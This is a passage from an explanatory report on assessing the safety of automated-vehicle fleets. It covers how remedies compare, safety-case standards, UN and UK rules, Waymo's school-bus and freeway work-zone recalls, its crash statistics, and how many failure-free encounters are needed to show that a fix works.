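as long as p × s is below 1. If s is 2 and the attack works 40% of the time, there will be 50 attempts and 20 successes. If a defence halves the success rate to 20%, there will be about 17 attempts and 3 successes. Halving the failure rate for an ordinary hazard halves the crashes, but here it cuts the successful attacks to a sixth. At a success rate of 50% or more, the attempts keep growing until the developer fixes the weakness or people lose interest. These numbers are invented, and the model ignores attackers who respond to a defence by trying something else, so a real defence may achieve less.

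One method can also affect every car that runs the same software. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) makes this point about failures in general. A fleet that shares one "computer driver" can improve all at once, but a power cut that disables traffic lights, an overloaded phone network or a faulty update could also cause many severe crashes at the same time. A yearly average would hide this danger.

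The assessor should list manipulations separately and record how feasible each one is, how many cars it could affect, its worst plausible result, and how quickly the operator could notice it and stop the fleet. A feasible method that could injure people across the fleet belongs near the top even if nobody has tried it.

### How an average can hide a danger to one group

Suppose driverless taxis replace human-driven ones in a city, and total serious injuries fall from 100 to 60 a year but rise from 1 to 4 among wheelchair users. The risk to wheelchair users may have quadrupled, but with numbers this small, the rise could also be chance. The assessor should therefore check how often the detector misses wheelchair users instead of waiting for more injuries.

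Koopman and Widen give a starker hypothetical in which road deaths fall by half but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They consider a lower total necessary but not sufficient, and expect the public to reject a system that moves risk onto a vulnerable group. They also cite the opposing argument that the technology should be deployed as soon as it reduces total harm, because more people would die while waiting for something better. This is a serious reason not to ban a service that saves lives overall, but it does little to justify leaving a known danger in place when the operator could slow the cars near school buses and keep most of the benefit.

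Breaking the total down by type of road user helps, but the categories may still be too broad. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites Waymo's claim of 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have. That figure combines all pedestrians, so it can't show whether children or disabled people benefited equally. The assessor should calculate the risk product for each group from that group's own encounters and failure rate.

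Comparing a fleet with an average can also make a benefit seem to come from the driving software when it came from something else. Koopman and Widen describe an imaginary fleet with 10% fewer deaths than the average for human drivers, entirely because every car has automatic emergency braking. Switching on the self-driving software makes the cars less safe, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of the brakes. They call this a risk subsidy. The comparison should use similar cars on similar roads, since in Pennsylvania the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five.

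### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy acts on different factors in the risk product. Retraining or adding a sensor lowers the chance of failure. Driving more slowly lowers the chance that a failure causes a crash and makes the remaining crashes less severe. Narrowing the operating domain reduces the number of encounters. The times below are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Main cost | How fast it acts | New failure to check for |
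|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Collecting and labelling examples, then repeating the tests | Weeks to months | The model gets worse at detecting something else |
| Add a sensor | Parts and fitting for every car, plus new fusion software | Months to years | False alarms, poor calibration and new disagreements between sensors |
| Slow down | Longer trips and delays for other traffic | Hours to days | Rear-end crashes and risky overtaking |
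| Narrow the operating domain | Lost trips, and no service for people in the excluded places | Hours to days | More driving on other roads; cars caught outside their limits when conditions change |
| Hand over to remote assistance | Trained staff and reliable connections | Days to weeks | Wrong advice, slow replies and too many requests at once |
| Withdraw the cars | The whole service and its income | Minutes to hours | Stranded passengers and cars blocking the road |

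Retraining is attractive because one update can improve every car, but it can fix one weakness and create another. When Katare and colleagues gave more weight to rare road users in training, one detector's score for cyclists fell slightly in one comparison. The developer should therefore repeat all the earlier tests after retraining, including those the old model passed.

Slowing down is one of the few remedies that help even if nobody knows why the detector fails, because a slower car needs less room to stop. On a fast road, though, a slow car may itself be a hazard.

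A narrower operating domain protects people only if the car can recognise the domain's limits. The Center for Auto Safety, a US campaign group, tells regulators in its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) to check that a car responds safely when outside its domain and complies promptly with emergency restrictions. A car that is barred from driving in fog but can't detect fog fails both checks.

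Remote assistance works only if the car asks for help, and it doesn't scale well in an emergency. Waymo has 70 agents for 3,000 cars, so a power cut that made a tenth of the fleet ask for help would produce about 300 requests, more than four for each agent.

### Choosing remedies for the two hazards

Suppose retraining would cut hazard B's failure rate from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20, but would take 13 weeks. In that time the fleet drives 52 million miles and would have about 2.6 crashes with barriers. Avoiding published roadworks could remove 90% of the encounters within a day or two, leaving about 0.3 crashes over the same period. The operator should reroute its cars now and keep them away from published roadworks while it retrains the model.

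Rerouting can also increase exposure to other hazards. If the detours use busier streets, the cars might meet hazard A 120 times per million miles instead of 100.

| Per million miles | Before rerouting | After rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes from A | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Crashes from B | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| All crashes | 0.060 | 0.017 |
| Serious crashes | 0.0030 | 0.0025 |

Total crashes are predicted to fall by 72%, but serious crashes by only 17%. The operator could also set a lower speed limit on the detours at night, which would reduce the danger from hazard A. The operator still has to check these predicted benefits in service, where some remedies have failed.

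Withdrawal makes sense when no narrower measure will contain the danger. This can happen when the failures are severe and nobody can say where they occur, when an attack is spreading faster than the developer can fix it, or when the people at risk are on every street the car uses. The operator should decide in advance who can order a withdrawal and what evidence they need, because a company that would lose income from a withdrawal has a reason to wait for more evidence.

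### Recording the decision in a safety case

UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For hazard B, the claim might be that the fleet will have no more than 0.01 crashes with barriers per million miles. The argument would be that rerouting removes 90% of the encounters. The evidence would be the city's roadworks records, compared with the barriers the fleet encountered.

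Writing the argument out this way exposes its weak points. For example, the 90% figure is too high if emergency repairs don't appear in the city's records. The safety case should include what would prove the claim wrong and what the operator would do if that happened. A reviewer with no stake in the launch date should try to find flaws in the argument.

UL 4600 is a US standard for safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third and most recent edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers risk mitigation, tools and processes over the system's whole life. But UL states that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, so a company that follows it may still have to defend choosing 0.01 crashes per million miles as its acceptable level. The standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

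ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals more directly with learned models. It covers safety requirements for AI in road vehicles, the data used to train and test it, and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It supplements ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Like UL 4600, it leaves the company to justify its own risk limits. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard but has to review it within a few years.

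### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 155, a cybersecurity regulation, has been in force since January 2021. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer can't get approval for a new type of vehicle without a system for finding, assessing and treating cyber risks. The manufacturer must also monitor attacks and report on them at least once a year. The regulation lists false satellite-positioning messages as a threat. It is less clear whether a printed pattern or a traffic cone counts, because the regulation concerns threats to electrical and electronic components, so approval doesn't necessarily mean a car has been tested for either.

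The UN's rules for automated driving are newer and come in two versions with different legal effects. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted one version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This version doesn't bind manufacturers by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to start adding all or part of such a text to its own rules, and must notify the forum if it decides it can't.

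The parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to some accounts, it was adopted in June, but the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in a notice dated 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of participating countries object within six months, and would come into force on the day of adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

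Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and UN News (2026) adds that the vehicle must record safety-relevant data. The general standard in Regulation 185 is that the system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The approval authority must therefore use its own judgement to decide whether the manufacturer ranked its hazards sensibly. The rules may change soon, since GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

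### The UK's draft rule on fairness

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The government published a draft of ten principles on 17 June 2026. Consultation ran until 9 September, and the final version was due to go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

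The sixth principle is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft doesn't define "disproportionate" or list the groups. A fourfold rise in risk for wheelchair users would presumably break the rule, but a 10% rise might not. Elsewhere the consultation sets a stricter standard, that better safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report that also opposes any increase in harm to a category of road user.

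The draft sets no numerical target for crashes. The government argues that early fleets in Britain will be too small to show reliably whether they meet one. Compliance with the fairness rule is even harder to check this way, because each group has fewer crashes than the whole population. A regulator that waits for injury figures could take years to find a disproportionate risk to children or wheelchair users, but the company's detection results for each group could reveal one before authorisation.

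## Checking in service whether the weakness is gone

A fix can pass every test before release and still fail on the road, where cars meet situations that the tests left out. An assessor can check a fix by comparing how often the fleet failed in the same situation before and after receiving it. In the United States, the best public starting point is the recall report, in which a company tells NHTSA what the defect was and how the company fixed it. The assessor should note the behaviour to look for, the cause the company gives, and the date the last car received the fix. Any later incident of the same behaviour counts against the fix, even if it has a different cause. In two Waymo recalls, the behaviour came back after the fix.

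### Passing stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, near students getting off, and past its extended stop arm. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a bus in this situation. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a single media report. It judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier incidents of this kind were likely, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

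Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. The cars had detected the buses and begun to yield, so a test of detection alone would have missed the fault.

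Waymo sent a corrected version to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of no collisions, but attributed 12 traffic tickets to the behaviour, the last on 14 November.

The school district in Austin, Texas, doubted that the problem was over. It told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after announcing the fix (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students got on and off buses, but Waymo refused. The company believed its software fixes were enough to improve safety, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks how a company should decide when to stop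 operating once there is proof that its cars break road rules. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case with a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin was picking up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

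The November fix may have worked as designed that morning, since the car stopped and asked for help, but the car still passed the bus. A test that covered only the cause in the recall report would have missed this failure. Testing the whole behaviour has to include the remote staff, for example by sending them recorded scenes of stopped buses and counting their wrong answers.

Another Waymo illegally passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA also wants to identify what caused these later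 incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026. The citation rate also gives Waymo's point some support. The 12 citations in the recall report came over about seven weeks. At that pace, the fleet would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and the November inquiry. If police and school districts issued tickets as readily as before, the cars probably did improve.

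But a citation requires someone to record the incident and issue a ticket. Waymo says that the first known event led to no citation and that the company found it through its own monitoring. The bus in the January case had cameras to record drivers who pass it, but buses in other districts may not. Citations also depend on the law, and California changed its rules on ticketing driverless cars only recently, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026). A better measure would be how many stopped school buses the cars met after March and how many they passed illegally, ticketed or not.

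### Driving into freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. A passenger in another May incident said his car sped up despite construction signs and lights, and police chased it, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

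Waymo decided on 8 June to recall the software on 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the cars put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a planning fault, "and/or" they failed to recognise the work zone, which is a perception fault. A better detector won't help a car that recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid something else. Because of the "and/or", an outsider can't tell how many incidents had each cause.

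In the first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements to keep its cars out of work zones and to detect when they were inside one, along with new operating procedures. In the 2 July version, Waymo specified that the new software recognises work zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. A tester can check each of these three changes separately. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned work zones better and let remote staff do more if a car entered one. It began updating the cars on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June.

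On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

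The three cars on Route 101 are the stronger evidence that the June fix was inadequate, because they repeated the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. The other incident may have fallen outside the fix, because the update improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when a car detects that it may be in a work zone. The DMV's condition for lifting the ban is broader, and requires evidence that the cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

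### What Waymo's crash figures measure

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
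| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that NHTSA requires, and the human figures from police records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Both sets of figures include crashes regardless of fault and count each vehicle involved, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts as two.

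Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%. Waymo's cars also make some trips empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But the airbag figures, which don't depend on passengers, show a similar reduction.

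The method is peer-reviewed, and Waymo publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a reliable comparison.

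An earlier study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), looked for conditions in which automated cars do worse. It compared 2,100 crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 involving human drivers. Automated vehicles generally did better than human-driven ones in similar situations, but their odds of a crash were about five times as high at dawn or dusk and twice as high when turning. The study combined different systems, most of them now old, and lacked data on how many miles each kind of vehicle drove in each lighting condition.

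Waymo's later figures are more reassuring about intersections. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, where human drivers would have had about 404. These include crashes involving cars going straight, so the figures don't isolate the risk of turning. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Waymo's comparison can't answer the question about dawn and dusk, because the human mileage data are yearly averages that don't separate times of day.

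### Why a good average can hide a repeated failure

Austin had at least 20 school-bus citations by December 2025, yet Waymo's injury-crash rate there is 84% below the human rate. The two figures don't conflict. None of the incidents in the school-bus recall led to a collision, so they added nothing to the injury figures. (The January collision with a child in Santa Monica presumably did count, since she reported minor injuries.)

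The average would barely change even if one software release had been much more dangerous than the rest. Waymo's cars ran the faulty school-bus release for about two months, or roughly 18 million miles. If that release had doubled their injury-crash rate, it would have added about 12 crashes to the roughly 182 on record, and Waymo's overall advantage would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

Waymo's figures are even less informative about the work zones. Scripps News, reporting on the California ban, cites Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, but that comparison covers only ordinary streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to make one for freeways. A regulator can therefore accept that Waymo prevents many injuries in cities and still have good reason to keep it off freeways.

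### What the public record leaves out

Federal crash reports leave out most near misses. Companies must report contact that causes damage or injury, but they don't have to report a car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in response to a news story, and later asked Waymo for video of incidents that the crash-reporting rules don't cover.

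Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a Waymo entered a closed lane and a lorry swerved into a barrier to avoid it, the crash might appear in the federal reports but wouldn't count in the comparison. Waymo excludes these crashes to match police data, which don't count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer, but also a poor way to find cars that cause other vehicles to crash.

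Missing exposure data are a bigger problem for checking a fix. Waymo publishes the miles it drives in each area, but an assessor also needs to know how many times its cars encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks for this number for every vehicle. Without it, 20 incidents could mean the cars fail once in 50 encounters or once in 50,000.

Companies also decide how to classify their own incidents. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the defect in its recall report, while Austin's school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December and Atlanta's had counted six illegal passes. Waymo may have been right to leave some out, because they had another cause or happened outside the period it covered. But anyone who took 12 as the total would underestimate the problem. (Tesla's own labels also made it hard for NHTSA to count crashes in poor visibility.)

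Journalists and residents can fill some of these gaps. In June 2026, a CNN analysis found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly behaved dangerously, according to Scripps News. The cars ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic, ignored emergency road closures and came within inches of pedestrians who were crossing legally. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents and that the vast majority of rides are uneventful.

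An assessor can't calculate a failure rate from CNN's count, because nobody knows how many rides went unrecorded or how many incidents went unnoticed. But the count can help the assessor decide what to look for. If several reports describe cars driving through emergency closures, the assessor can ask the company how often its cars encountered such closures and request recordings of each case.

### How many clean encounters are enough

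If a car fails in a share p of encounters, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np)

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n encounters falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a fleet has had no failures in n encounters, an assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 comparable encounters, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The calculation for ISO 21448's stopping rule is the same, but uses miles instead of encounters.

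Each failure raises the number of encounters needed to support the same claim.

| Failures found | Encounters needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

As with that stopping rule, the company has to fix the number of encounters before it starts.

The same arithmetic shows how easily an ineffective fix can seem to work. Suppose the cars passed 1 in every 500 stopped school buses before an update, and then met 500 more without passing any. If the update did nothing, the chance of that result would still be 37%. The chance of meeting 1,500 without passing any would be only 5%.

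The encounters have to be comparable and reasonably independent. An assessor can learn little from 3,000 stops behind a bus on a straight road about a car approaching from a side street, as in Atlanta. If 100 cars pass the same roadworks in one night, they provide less evidence than 100 cars passing different roadworks, so the assessor should count separate sites as well as cars.

The estimated failure rate also depends on how many failures the company's monitoring catches. If it catches only half, 3,000 encounters with no recorded failure support a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 500. An assessor can check the monitoring by having an independent person review a random sample of the encounters that the company recorded as free of failures.

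After a software change, the company may have to start counting encounters again. Waymo's cars already had the feature that keeps them from blocking buses before August 2025, but the failure appeared only when an update changed a different part of the software. Thousands of encounters without a failure in July would not have shown whether the September version would fail. If the new version has encountered only 300 buses without failing, those encounters support a failure rate below about 1 in 100. The company can replay earlier encounters through each new version before release, which should catch some failures. However, a replay doesn't show how other road users would have reacted if the car had behaved differently, so the company still needs new encounters on the road.

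California could use this approach before it lets Waymo back on its freeways. Waymo is still testing there with specialists behind the wheel, so it can record each work zone its cars encounter and count how often a specialist has to stop a car from entering a closed lane. It should count closed ramps, closed lanes and police traffic breaks separately, because success with one is weak evidence of success with the others.

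The acceptable failure rate depends on how many work zones the fleet will pass. If it passes 5,000 a week, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about five cars a week driving into places where people are working. To support a limit of one such incident every ten weeks, Waymo would need about 150,000 comparable encounters without a failure. Supervised testing alone is unlikely to provide that many, so the DMV would also need track tests, replays and a gradual return to service, with a rule agreed in advance for taking the cars off the freeway again.
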